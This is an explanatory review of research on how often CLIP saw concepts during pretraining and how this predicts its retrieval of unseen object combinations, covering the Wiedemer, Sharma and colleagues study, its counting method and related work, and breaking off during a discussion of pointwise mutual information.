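# Does pretraining frequency predict how CLIP handles unseen combinations of objects? The study by Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues

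## CLIP and the earlier finding on how often it must see a concept

CLIP is a neural network that matches images with text, and many image-search and image-recognition systems build on it. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP can handle scenes whose objects appeared separately in its training data but never together, and that it does better the more often each object appeared in that data.

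Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts learned in other combinations. Someone who knows giraffes from the zoo and escalators from the shopping centre will recognize a photograph of a giraffe on an escalator without having seen one before. It is less clear that a network trained on web images can do the same, since it might have stored whole scenes instead of their parts. The question became pressing because of an earlier result, partly by the same researchers, on how many examples CLIP needs for even one object.

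### How CLIP works

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021 and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. Other groups have since trained their own CLIP models on public collections of images and captions. These open models matter most here because anyone can search their pretraining corpora, the collections they learned from.

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The model trains on batches of image-caption pairs. For each caption, it computes a similarity to every image in the batch and converts these similarities into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right image; *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language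 Models* (2026) gives the full formula. Lowering the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The captions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images separately, though some captions describe their images poorly.

To classify a picture with CLIP, one writes a caption for each possible class ("a photo of a goldfish", "a photo of a tench"), encodes the picture and the captions, and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. In text-to-image retrieval, the model ranks a pool of images by their similarity to a caption, and in image-to-text retrieval it ranks captions by their similarity to an image. The usual score is Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct match is among the top k results. If the right photograph ranks seventh, the query counts as a success for Recall@10 but not for Recall@5. With 1,000 images in the pool and one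 right answer, random ranking would give a Recall@10 of 1%.

Both uses are called "zero-shot", which can be misleading. In its older sense, the term means recognizing a class that was absent from the training data. With CLIP, it usually means only that nobody trained the model further for the task, so the goldfish classifier is zero-shot even if the corpus contains a hundred thousand goldfish. As Guo and Wray (2026) point out in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, a zero-shot test therefore rules out adaptation to the task but not earlier exposure to the things in it.

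### Counting what the models had seen

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured that exposure in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation tasks: 17 for classification, two for retrieval and eight for image generation. A concept was a class name or, for retrieval and generation, a noun in a test caption or prompt. Most are objects, though some are scenes (abbey) or activities (brushing teeth). They compared how often each concept occurs in a corpus with how well models trained on that corpus handle it. The comparison covered ten CLIP models, 24 models that generate images from text, and five corpora: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The number in a corpus's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

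To count concepts, the pipeline first processes the captions. It uses a language tool to reduce each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" becomes "dog", and builds an index that lists the pairs containing each word. For a concept of several words, it looks up each word and keeps the pairs that contain all of them.

To find concepts in the images, Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a tagging model that takes a list of concepts with short descriptions, here written by GPT-4, and estimates the probability that each concept is in the picture. They counted a concept as present if its probability was above 0.7. A concept's pretraining frequency is the number of image-caption pairs in which it was found in both the caption and the image. For example, a photograph of only sand and water captioned "my dog at the beach" adds one to the count for beach but nothing to the count for dog.

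The high threshold was deliberately chosen for precision, though it meant missing some true occurrences. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) later found that RAM++'s confidence scores can be miscalibrated when the concept list is very diverse. Their list had about 19,000 entries, and they added a second model that had to locate each object in the picture.

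The 2024 results also suggest that the counts miss some occurrences. For models trained on LAION-400M, concepts with a count of zero score about as well as concepts with a count between one and ten. One mid-sized model scores 47.4% on the first group and 46.4% on the second. This is probably mostly because the counter overlooked some concepts among hundreds of millions of pairs, though CLIP may also recognize some concepts that were absent from its training data. Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main plots because the estimates are noisy, and reported that the trend survives when they are included. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that CLIP never saw a concept, which will matter when the counts are for combinations of objects.

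Udandarao and colleagues also used the two lists to measure how often captions fail to match their images. They called a pair misaligned if its caption and image shared no listed concept. By this measure, 5.3% of LAION-400M and 36.5% of YFCC-15M is misaligned, with the other three corpora between 14% and 18%. They checked 200 random pairs by hand from each of four corpora and got similar figures, including 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC-15M. The YFCC-15M figure is probably high because its pairs come from the photo site Flickr, where people write more about the occasion than about what is in the frame.

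### The log-linear trend

With frequencies in hand, Udandarao and colleagues sorted the concepts into bins by frequency and averaged performance within each bin. What came out was a log-linear trend:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in frequency is associated with the same gain, b. For example, if b were ten points and a model recognized objects with 100 matching training pairs 30% of the time, its accuracy would be 40% for objects with 1,000 pairs, 50% for those with 10,000, and 60% for those with 100,000. The first ten-point gain would require 900 additional pairs, and the last would require 90,000. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth.

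The measured curves are less regular. A CLIP model trained on CC-12M with the ViT-B-16 image encoder, a common mid-sized design, averaged 25.6% on concepts that occur one to ten times, and then 32.1%, 45.7% and 57.1% in the next three tenfold bins. The average rises each time, but by unequal amounts. Some curves dip at the highest frequencies. Udandarao and colleagues suspect the words are the cause, because "watch" and "bear" have several meanings, and "dog" covers so many different-looking animals that a high count gives little information about any one of them.

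The trend held for classification and retrieval, for different prompt wordings, and when concepts were counted in captions alone or images alone. It also held for SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of CLIP training meant to generalize better. For image generators, automatic scores rose with frequency, but existing human ratings were inconsistent. The team therefore ran its own small study, in which six people judged generated portraits of 360 public figures, and found the trend again.

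The apparent effect of frequency might really be an effect of similarity, because a corpus with many pictures of a concept is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures, which would help any model. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues took LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, removed the 50 million samples most similar to test images, and examined a model trained on the remaining 150 million. Absolute performance dropped substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The paper's main text refers to similarity to the test sets in general, but its appendix specifies similarity to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. The control is therefore tighter for ImageNet than for the other tasks.

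The other control used a different corpus, SynthCI-30M, which consists of 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions. Its makers chose the mix of concepts instead of taking what the web offered. The trend also appeared in this corpus.

These controls cannot show whether models do badly on rare concepts *because* those concepts are rare. The curves compare different concepts within one model rather than following one concept as its frequency rises. Rare concepts may simply be harder, and the team's own test of them gives some reason to suspect this.

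### Rare concepts and "Let It Wag!"

In every corpus, a few concepts are very common and over two thirds occur at almost negligible rates for the size of the corpus, a pattern known as a long tail. Largely the same concepts are common or rare in each corpus. Their frequencies correlate at between 0.63 and 0.97, although the corpora differ a hundredfold in size and were filtered differently. Collecting more web data therefore mostly adds examples of concepts that were already common.

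Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, with about 130,000 hand-checked images from web searches. The median concept has a frequency of about 98. They ran 40 CLIP models on the test and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet. In the main text they report a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, but in the full results in their appendix the gap ranges from 11.5 to almost 37 points and exceeds 20 for 26 of the 40 models. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on "Let It Wag!". Larger models seem to be catching up, since among high-capacity models each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

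Much of the list is bird species, dog breeds, snakes and aircraft types. Most people also find it hard to tell a Cassin's finch from other finches, even if they have seen many finches, so the gap to ImageNet probably reflects both how rare these concepts are and how hard they are to tell apart.

A better test would change how often rare concepts appear in training and keep everything else the same. Two studies from 2026 come close to this. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, grouped training images into some 50,000 clusters by visual similarity, then drew from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2. A cluster a thousand times larger than another therefore supplies only about four times as many samples. On LAION-400M, with the same number of training samples in both runs,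 accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" rose from 31.9% under random sampling to 42.1%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.0%. A smaller part of the gain came from drawing a new selection in every pass through the data. On another corpus, new selections alone added 0.7 points on the rare concepts, while rebalancing alone added 8.2.

This is roughly what we would expect from a log-linear trend. If every tenfold change in the number of samples changes accuracy by the same amount, a common concept can give up many samples and lose little accuracy, while a rare one gains a lot from a few more. In one of the comparisons by Liang and colleagues, though, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 74.7% on a test of car models while it rose from 50.7% to 65.2% on a test of bird species.

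Ghosh and colleagues rebalanced by named concept instead of by cluster. From every 20,480 candidate pairs they kept the 4,096 that covered the concepts most evenly. In short training runs this raised the score on "Let It Wag!" from 5.1% to 7.5% and on ImageNet from 17.3% to 21.9%. Together the two studies make it unlikely that CLIP does better on frequent concepts only because they are easier. But rebalancing has not closed the gap between the two benchmarks. The best model of Liang and colleagues, also a ViT-B-16, reached 72.6% on ImageNet and 52.0% on "Let It Wag!".

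Models other than CLIP may also do worse on rarer concepts. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, do worse on emotions with rarer names. This evidence is weaker because the frequencies come from Google Books, as the models' training data isn't available to count.

### From single concepts to combinations

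Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts one at a time and listed combinations among their open questions. Their 4,029 concepts form about eight million pairs and almost eleven billion triples, which is far more triples than LAION-400M has images. If CLIP had to follow a separate log-linear curve for every combination, it would need thousands of pictures of giraffes on escalators, thousands more of giraffes on ferries, and so on, which no corpus could supply. If it instead learns giraffes and escalators separately and can combine them, it needs enough pictures only of the single objects, and a rare scene made of common things requires no extra data.

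Yash Sharma, Ameya Prabhu and Matthias Bethge, who co-wrote the earlier study, later tested which of these is closer to the truth with Thaddäus Wiedemer and Wieland Brendel. They adapted the same caption-and-image counting pipeline, so anything RAM++ misses in the first study it can also miss in the second.

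## How the study selected object combinations missing from the training data

Wiedemer and Sharma jointly led the project and share first authorship. Sharma collected the data with input from Wiedemer and Prabhu, and the two lead authors did the final analysis. The paper was on the schedule of the *Compositional Learning* workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and was not part of the main programme. The workshop met in Vancouver on 15 December 2024, with Bethge among its organizers. Submissions could have at most four pages of content, and there were no official proceedings (NeurIPS, 2024). The team posted the paper on arXiv on 17 February 2025. The paper's short format probably explains why it covers some of the choices below in only a sentence or two.

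### Earlier benchmarks and their overlap with training data

A high score on new combinations is evidence of compositional generalization only if the combinations are new to the model. Wiedemer and colleagues objected that most compositional benchmarks for models like CLIP had been built without checking this against the training data.

Later work shows how much tests can overlap with training data. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined ARO VG-A, a test in which the model must choose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped. They compared its attribute-object pairings with those in COCO, a captioned photo collection that researchers often use to train CLIP further. Only 1.2% of the samples shared no pairing with COCO. The right captions also overlapped with COCO more often than the wrong ones (79.8% against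 41.8%), so a model could score well by picking the more familiar caption. The images can overlap too. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) points out that several benchmarks, including ARO and SugarCrepe, take their images from COCO or Visual Genome, another annotated photo collection.

*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) had already checked for overlap with the training data. It extracted objects, attributes and relations from the captions of CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M, then sorted captioned regions of real photographs by whether the corpus contained their combinations. Models did worse when all the parts of a caption were familiar but at least one combination was new. Recall@1 fell by 2 to 4 points for models trained on the two smaller corpora and by up to 6 for those trained on LAION-400M. When the wrong captions differed from the right one in a single object,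 attribute or relation, the largest drop was 12.5 points. Wiedemer and colleagues wrongly list *CREPE* among the benchmarks that ignore overlap, though it did search only the captions, not the images.

Wiedemer and colleagues do acknowledge one exception, *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2024). Abbasi and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet class names with 140 adjectives and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 combinations, such as a straw bathtub and a fluffy warplane. Human evaluators removed pictures that did not show both the object and the attribute. The team then removed every combination whose two words appeared in the same caption in any of several large corpora, even if the words were unrelated. Finally, they searched the corpora for similar-looking images and discarded any picture with a close match. About 21,000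 combinations and 60,000 images remained.

For each image, CLIP models had to choose the right combination from all 21,000. A large model trained on LAION data chose correctly for 64.6% of the images, OpenAI's model of the same design for 52.3%, and a smaller model trained on YFCC for only 12.2%. Random guessing would be correct about 0.005% of the time. The more accurate models also tended to represent attributes and objects in more separate parts of their vectors, most clearly in the text encoder. Abbasi and colleagues think this separation is what enables models to recognize the combinations, but the evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in size and training data.

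This is a much stricter check than most, but the images are synthetic and each shows a single object. The filtering also favours combinations that an image generator can draw convincingly, which may also be easier for CLIP.

### The selection rule

Wiedemer and colleagues filtered existing test data to find real photographs of object combinations absent from the training data. They started with two standard retrieval test sets, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, which contain 1,000 and 5,000 photographs with about five captions each.

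Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues take their criteria from *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), which studies how neural networks handle language. To test whether a network can recombine familiar words, Hupkes and colleagues look for two words that both appear in the training corpus but never in the same context, and whose combination is plausible given the rest of the corpus.

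Wiedemer and colleagues used 945 nouns that Udandarao and colleagues had collected from the captions of the two retrieval sets. As in the earlier study, they counted an object as present in a training pair only if they found it in both the caption and the image. This requirement limits the study to tangible objects, because actions and styles are harder to detect reliably in images.

They then computed the co-occurrence frequency of each test sample, the number of training pairs that contain all of its objects:

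f∩(x) = |{d ∈ D : o ∈ d for every object o in x}|

Here x is the test sample, D is the pretraining corpus, d is one image-caption pair in it, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". A sample enters the test set if f∩(x) = 0 and each of its objects occurs at least once in the corpus. For example, a sample with a dog and an umbrella qualifies if the corpus has pairs with dogs and pairs with umbrellas but none with both. The scenes come from real photographs, so they don't need a separate check for plausibility.

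The counts depend on the corpus, so each corpus has its own test set. A caption's combination of objects may be missing from CC-3M but present in LAION-400M. The percentages below are shares of the samples whose objects each occur in the corpus.

| Corpus | Unseen combinations, text-to-image | Unseen combinations, image-to-text |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 11,879 (44.4%) | 4,417 (97.8%) |
| CC-12M | 8,487 (31.2%) | 4,736 (95.8%) |
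| YFCC-15M | 6,108 (22.1%) | 4,258 (89.6%) |
| SynthCI-30M | 9,440 (35.8%) | 4,432 (96.7%) |
| LAION-400M | 4,690 (17.3%) | 4,101 (89.0%) |

Among the four web corpora, larger ones leave fewer captions with unseen combinations. Models trained on different corpora are therefore tested on different captions, so a gap between their scores may partly reflect differences in how difficult the test sets are.

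The image-to-text percentages are much higher. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute this to background objects, which many photographs contain but captions mention inconsistently. The more objects a sample has, the less likely any one training pair is to contain them all.

### One number for several objects

The study also needed a measure of how often the model had seen the parts of each combination. For this, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of the objects' pretraining frequencies, the sample frequency:

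f_avg(x) = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

They multiply the frequencies because of an assumption about retrieval. Imagine a simple search engine that first finds all pictures with a dog and then keeps those that also have an umbrella. If its success with dogs is independent of its success with umbrellas, then

P(correct | dog and umbrella) = P(correct | dog) × P(correct | umbrella)

and poor recognition of either object lowers the result, however good the other is.

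Suppose the corpus has 1,000,000 samples of one object and 100 of another. The ordinary mean of these counts is about 500,000, but their geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Adding 900 samples of the rare object brings its count to 1,000 and raises the geometric mean to about 31,600. Getting the same increase from the common object would take 9,000,000 more samples.

Two objects with 10,000 samples each also have a geometric mean of 10,000, so sample frequency cannot distinguish a balanced pair from a very unbalanced one. Whether this matters depends on how recognition of single objects improves with frequency. In the earlier log-linear example (30% success at 100 samples, ten points more per tenfold increase), the balanced pair would succeed 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, and the unbalanced pair 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. Pairs with the same sample frequency would always have the same chance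 of success only if the chance of recognizing a single object grew as a power of its frequency, which is not the curve in the earlier study.

The measure also doesn't account for the number of objects. Under the same assumptions, the imaginary search engine would succeed on five objects with 10,000 samples each only 3% of the time, yet their sample frequency is the same as the balanced pair's. Real captions with many objects may not be this hard, because each extra object also helps to rule out wrong pictures, an effect the imaginary search engine doesn't include.

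### From frequencies to predictions

Each test sample has a sample frequency and a score, which is 1 if a correct match was among the top k results and 0 if not. Before fitting, Wiedemer and colleagues used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, to remove samples with outlying frequencies. The usual rule drops values that lie more than 1.5 times this distance outside the two percentiles. If the percentiles were 2,000 and 10,000, the limits would be −10,000 and 22,000. Frequencies can't be negative, so in data with a long tail this mostly removes samples made of very common objects. Udandarao and colleagues had used the same technique to drop frequency bins that contained very few concepts.

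They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a frequency into a probability of success:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × f_avg))

The fitted α and β are the values that make the probabilities best match the observed successes and failures. A positive β means that success becomes more likely as frequency rises. Unlike a straight line, the curve stays between 0 and 1.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and fitted the curve again to each one. If the curves differ little, the trend does not depend on a few unusual data points. That makes the fit more trustworthy as a description of the test set, but it doesn't show how well the curve would predict new data. Testing that would require data kept out of the fitting.

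### What "unseen" means

For a sample with two objects, a co-occurrence frequency of zero matches the condition of Hupkes and colleagues, because the counter found each object in the training data but never both in the same pair. With three or more objects, the rule is looser. A photograph of a dog, a surfboard and an umbrella counts as an unseen combination if no training pair has all three, even if thousands have a dog on a surfboard and thousands more have a dog under an umbrella. A sample with five objects contains 25 groups of two to four objects, and the model may have seen all of them in training.

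Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how to account for such partial co-occurrences. The problem is probably worst for image-to-text retrieval, where background objects make the lists long and around nine in ten samples or more count as unseen. Many of these may be familiar scenes with one extra object. Reporting the two-object samples separately would have given a cleaner test.

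It also seems likely that some of the "unseen" combinations appeared in CLIP's training images. This is an inference from the counting method, and nobody has measured how often it happens. A training photo may show a dog beside an umbrella while its caption mentions only the dog. That photo and caption then add nothing to the count for umbrella, or for dog and umbrella together. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people systematically leave out certain types of information when they caption images, and that public image-text corpora lack it as a result.

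It is less clear how much such a photo teaches CLIP about the combination, because the image encoder processes both objects but the caption has no word for the umbrella. One could therefore defend the rule as a count of the image-caption pairs in which CLIP could connect both objects with their names. But this defence does not cover synonyms, because the caption search looks for the listed noun itself. For example, "a puppy under a parasol" would presumably not count for either dog or umbrella.

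Combinations are also easier to miss than single objects, because missing any one object means missing the combination. Suppose the pipeline registered each object half the time, independently of the others. If two objects appeared together in five image-text pairs in the training data, there would be a 24% chance that the pipeline missed the combination all five times. For a group of five objects, the chance would be 85%. Udandarao and colleagues could leave zero counts out of their main plots, but every test sample of interest in the later study has a zero count.

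These errors could also affect the trend that the regression measures, because common objects are more likely to appear together unnoticed. If two objects each occurred in 100,000 of LAION-400M's pairs, independently of each other, about 25 pairs would contain both by chance. With 1,000 occurrences each, the expected number is 0.0025. The "unseen" samples with the highest sample frequencies are therefore the most likely to contain combinations that were in the training data, which could by itself make performance rise with frequency. The pipeline also records which objects it finds in the images alone, so the study could have excluded any combination whose objects all appeared in one training image, whatever its caption. This would have removed some of these cases.

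## What the retrieval tests found and what follows from them

Wiedemer and colleagues tested eleven CLIP models, all of the original 2021 design. They used two models trained on CC-3M and two trained on CC-12M, in each case one with a ViT-B-16 image encoder and one with RN50, a ResNet, which is an older type of network. For YFCC-15M they used the same two encoders and a deeper ResNet, RN101. For LAION-400M they used three ViT encoders (B-32, B-16 and the larger L-14), and for SynthCI-30M only ViT-B-16. The ten models trained on web data have the same combinations of encoder and corpus as the ten in the earlier study.

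### Recall on seen and unseen combinations

The paper plots its results as curves and has no table of recall scores or slopes, so the table below gives the lowest and highest marks, in percent, on the vertical axis of each plot for unseen combinations. These ranges are rough, and where a plot shows several models, the range also reflects differences between them.

| Corpus | Text-to-image Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
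|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 10–30 | 30–50 | 40–60 | 20–30 | 30–60 | 50–70 |
| CC-12M | 20–40 | 50–70 | 60–70 | 30–50 | 60–80 | 70–90 |
| YFCC-15M | 15–30 | 40–50 | 50–65 | 30–50 | 50–70 | 60–80 |
| LAION-400M | 40–60 | 60–90 | 70–90 | 50–80 | 70–90 | 80–100 |
| SynthCI-30M | 25–35 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 30–50 | 60–80 | 70–80 |

All of these results are far above chance. A random ranking of COCO's 5,000 photographs would put the right one in the top ten 0.2% of the time.

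In text-to-image retrieval, the models do about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones. The Recall@10 plots have the same axis marks for both groups on four of the five corpora, and on YFCC-15M the marks go slightly higher for unseen combinations.

This is slightly better than expected, because the unseen combinations consist of rarer objects. Their frequency axes end at a third to a half of the values for seen combinations (about 10,000 against 30,000 on CC-3M). If recall rises with frequency, the unseen group should do somewhat worse even if novelty has no effect. A likely reason it doesn't is that captions with unseen combinations tend to name more objects, and a caption naming more objects fits fewer photographs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues did not match the two groups on the number of objects, so novelty may lower recall without the comparison showing it.

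For image-to-text retrieval, Wiedemer and colleagues report a slightly larger gap in favour of seen combinations. But few photographs count as seen: 98 for CC-3M, 152 for SynthCI-30M, 210 for CC-12M and around 500 for each of the other two. With 98 photographs, a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The trend with frequency

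Recall rises with sample frequency on every corpus, for both seen and unseen combinations. All the fits in the main Recall@10 plots have p < 0.01, meaning that if frequency and success were unrelated, a trend this strong would turn up less than 1% of the time. But with thousands of captions, even a weak trend can reach this threshold, and the captions are not fully independent, since about five describe each photograph. The plots for Recall@5 and Recall@1 show similar trends at lower levels.

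The trend is easiest to read for SynthCI-30M, which has only one model. That model's text-to-image Recall@10 on unseen combinations rises very roughly from 60% to 70% as sample frequency goes from near zero to about 80,000. Frequency is therefore somewhat informative about average recall over many captions, but not very informative about whether a particular search will succeed. Wiedemer and colleagues write that frequency predicts performance "accurately", but they report no measure of prediction error.

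Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues describe the relation as approximately linear, except that it flattens for the best models as recall approaches 100%. I don't think this conflicts with the log-linear trend of Udandarao and colleagues, in which equal gains require ever larger amounts of data.

The plots use a linear frequency axis, the outlier rule removed the highest frequencies, and a logistic curve is nearly straight between 30% and 70%. Even if recall rose quickly at first and then slowly, the fit would look almost straight. Wiedemer and colleagues did not compare their fit with one on the logarithm of frequency, so the plots do not show whether recall rises steadily with frequency or slows down.

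Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues use SynthCI-30M to control for the source of the data, and the trend appears there too. They add that more combinations are unseen in this corpus than in the web corpora, which is true of the three larger web corpora but not of CC-3M. The control makes it less likely that the trend comes from some peculiarity of web data, though it rests on a single model.

### Does CLIP separate objects and recombine them?

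Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to "disentangle" objects and can recombine them. Objects do not appear independently in training pictures. Forks, for instance, mostly appear with plates. A model that had stored fork and plate as one unit should do badly when a fork lies next to something else. Recall on unseen combinations is high and follows how often the individual objects appear in training, so the researchers infer that CLIP has an independent understanding of each object.

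The results support a modest version of this. CLIP can apparently recognize a giraffe alongside objects it never saw one with, which would be hard for a model that had only memorized whole scenes. But retrieval may not even require recognizing both objects. Suppose the caption is "a giraffe on an escalator" and only three of the 5,000 photographs show an escalator. A model that ignores the giraffe can still rank the right photograph in the top three, which counts as a success for Recall@5 and Recall@10. Recall@1 is stricter, but one distinctive object can be enough there too. Deleting one object from each caption and measuring how far the right photograph falls in the ranking would be a simple way to check this, but the study did not include such a test.

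A model may use every object in a caption without capturing how the objects relate. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this on COCO and Flickr30k, with the same numbers of test photographs as Wiedemer and colleagues. They shuffled the words in the captions and ran the searches again with OpenAI's ViT-B-32 model. For example, "the grass is eating the horse" could become "eating the grass horse is the".

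| Captions | COCO, text-to-image Recall@5 | Flickr30k, text-to-image Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.7% | 83.5% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 48.0% | 77.0% |
| All words shuffled | 42.2% | 69.4% |

When all the words in a caption are shuffled, CLIP keeps about three quarters of its recall on COCO and more than four fifths on Flickr30k. Cutting each photograph into nine patches and shuffling them has a similar effect. Word order and layout make some difference, but CLIP achieves most of its recall without them. A shuffled caption still names the same objects, and sample frequency measures only those objects.

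When Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested relations directly, CLIP did much worse. Choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, where chance is 50%. They suggest that the training objective is responsible, because a batch of web captions seldom contains two with the same words in a different order, so a model can reach a low loss by matching words to things. When they trained CLIP further on COCO with rearranged captions as wrong answers, its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%, which supports this explanation.

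The ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-400M, one of the model types in the retrieval study, has since scored about 8% on a test of this kind, where chance is 16.7%. The test was *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark built on single edits. So a model can have high recall on unseen combinations and still be very poor at telling similar scenes apart. Peng and colleagues also found that accuracy falls on unseen bindings of attributes to objects, and *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the co-occurrence of words in pretraining matters. These results make it doubtful that CLIP understands objects fully independently of one another.

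Wiedemer and colleagues limit their claim to combinations of objects. They expect the result to extend to some cases with a single object, such as an object with an attribute, a foreground with a background, or a shape with a texture, because the parts are roughly independent. They are less confident about scenes in which several objects each have their own attributes, where they write that scaling "may not be as readily predictable".

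### Are rare objects the bottleneck?

Wiedemer and colleagues also conclude that underrepresented objects limit compositional generalization. They reason that sample frequency predicts recall and is calculated by multiplying the frequencies of the individual objects.

However, the multiplication is an assumption built into the measure rather than a finding. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues chose the geometric mean in advance and did not compare it with the ordinary mean or with the frequency of the rarest object alone. If rare objects are the bottleneck, the rarest object's frequency should predict recall about as well as the geometric mean, or better. Doubling the count of a rare object changes the geometric mean exactly as much as doubling the count of a common one, so the rare object matters more only because doubling its count takes fewer new pictures.

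The conclusion is still plausible on other grounds. If a search needs both objects, and CLIP recognizes one 90% of the time and the other 30%, it succeeds 27% of the time. Improving recognition of the weaker object by ten points raises this to 36%, while the same improvement for the stronger one raises it only to 30%. The plots may also understate the role of frequency. Objects that are rare in the training data are probably rare among the test photographs too, so a caption that mentions one should be easier to match to the right photograph. Yet recall is lower for captions with rare objects.

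As in the earlier study, though, some rare objects may simply be harder to recognize, in which case more pictures of them might help less than the trend suggests.

### Would balancing the data help?

Wiedemer and colleagues recommend that people who build training sets balance how often objects occur. They expect this to improve CLIP's efficiency and accuracy without more data. This prediction is based on the correlation, as they did not retrain any model on balanced data.

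The prediction is reasonable, and rebalancing has since helped models classify rare concepts. But if the corpus stays the same size, adding pictures of rare objects means removing pictures of common ones. Captions made up of common objects could then become harder to match, and the net effect on recall would depend on how many such captions the test contains. Retrieval may also need a different remedy from classification. Ghosh and colleagues, a team that includes Bethge, balanced concepts to improve classification, but for retrieval they favoured training images with many objects.

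### How the result fits the earlier study

The two papers are compatible because CLIP can need a lot of data to learn individual objects, as the earlier paper emphasizes, and still generalize well to unseen combinations of them, as the later one emphasizes.

The 945 nouns in the retrieval study form 945 × 944 / 2 = 446,040 pairs and about 140 million triples. Suppose CLIP needed 1,000 examples of each thing it learned to recognize. Learning the objects individually would take 945,000 examples, while learning every pair separately would take 446 million, more than the number of images in LAION-400M, although one image can contain several pairs. The retrieval results suggest that CLIP is closer to learning objects individually, at least for finding the right photograph, and that nobody has to collect examples of every pair.

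Combining objects removes the need for examples of each combination, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to learn each object. On the log-linear trend, the next fixed gain in accuracy would still raise the total from 945,000 examples to 9.45 million.

Wiedemer and colleagues introduce compositional generalization as a possible way around such inefficient scaling, since a model could handle rare observations by combining common concepts. This works for a rare scene made of common things, such as a giraffe on an escalator. For a rare object, such as a wormsnake, CLIP would have to combine more familiar features, such as shape, colour and scales. The study treats objects as the smallest units, so it provides no evidence on whether CLIP can do that. If rare objects are the bottleneck, the problem that Udandarao and colleagues described remains in the new results.

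It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other models. Wiedemer and colleagues left other CLIP variants, image-generating diffusion models and language models for later work, and their largest web corpus has 400 million pairs. More data and a bigger network of the same design may not do much to help CLIP tell similar scenes apart. In *CompoSET*, ViT-H-14, a much larger CLIP model trained on the roughly two billion pairs of LAION-2B, scores 8.4%, about the same as the ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-400M.

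## Experiments that control the combinations directly

The retrieval study could test only the combinations in its two photo collections. Other researchers have chosen the combinations themselves, either by building test images around particular pairs of objects or by deciding which combinations appear in a model's training data. Their results give less support to the idea that CLIP recombines objects freely.

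### Common objects in unusual company

Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie published the most direct challenge, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, in July 2025. They cite the retrieval study for its result on single objects, then ask whether CLIP recognizes a common object less well when the object appears beside something unusual.

Counting how often two objects occur together would not answer this, because rare pairs tend to consist of rare objects. Qu and Xie therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

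PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that a caption contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both words. Suppose a corpus has a million captions and two words appear in 10,000 captions each. By chance, they would appear together in about 100 captions. If they appear together in 1,000, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3, and if they appear together in only 10, it is about −2.3. Two rarer words that appear in 1,000 captions each would share about one caption by chance, so sharing ten gives them the same PMI of 2.3. A pair therefore doesn't get a low PMI just because its words are rare.

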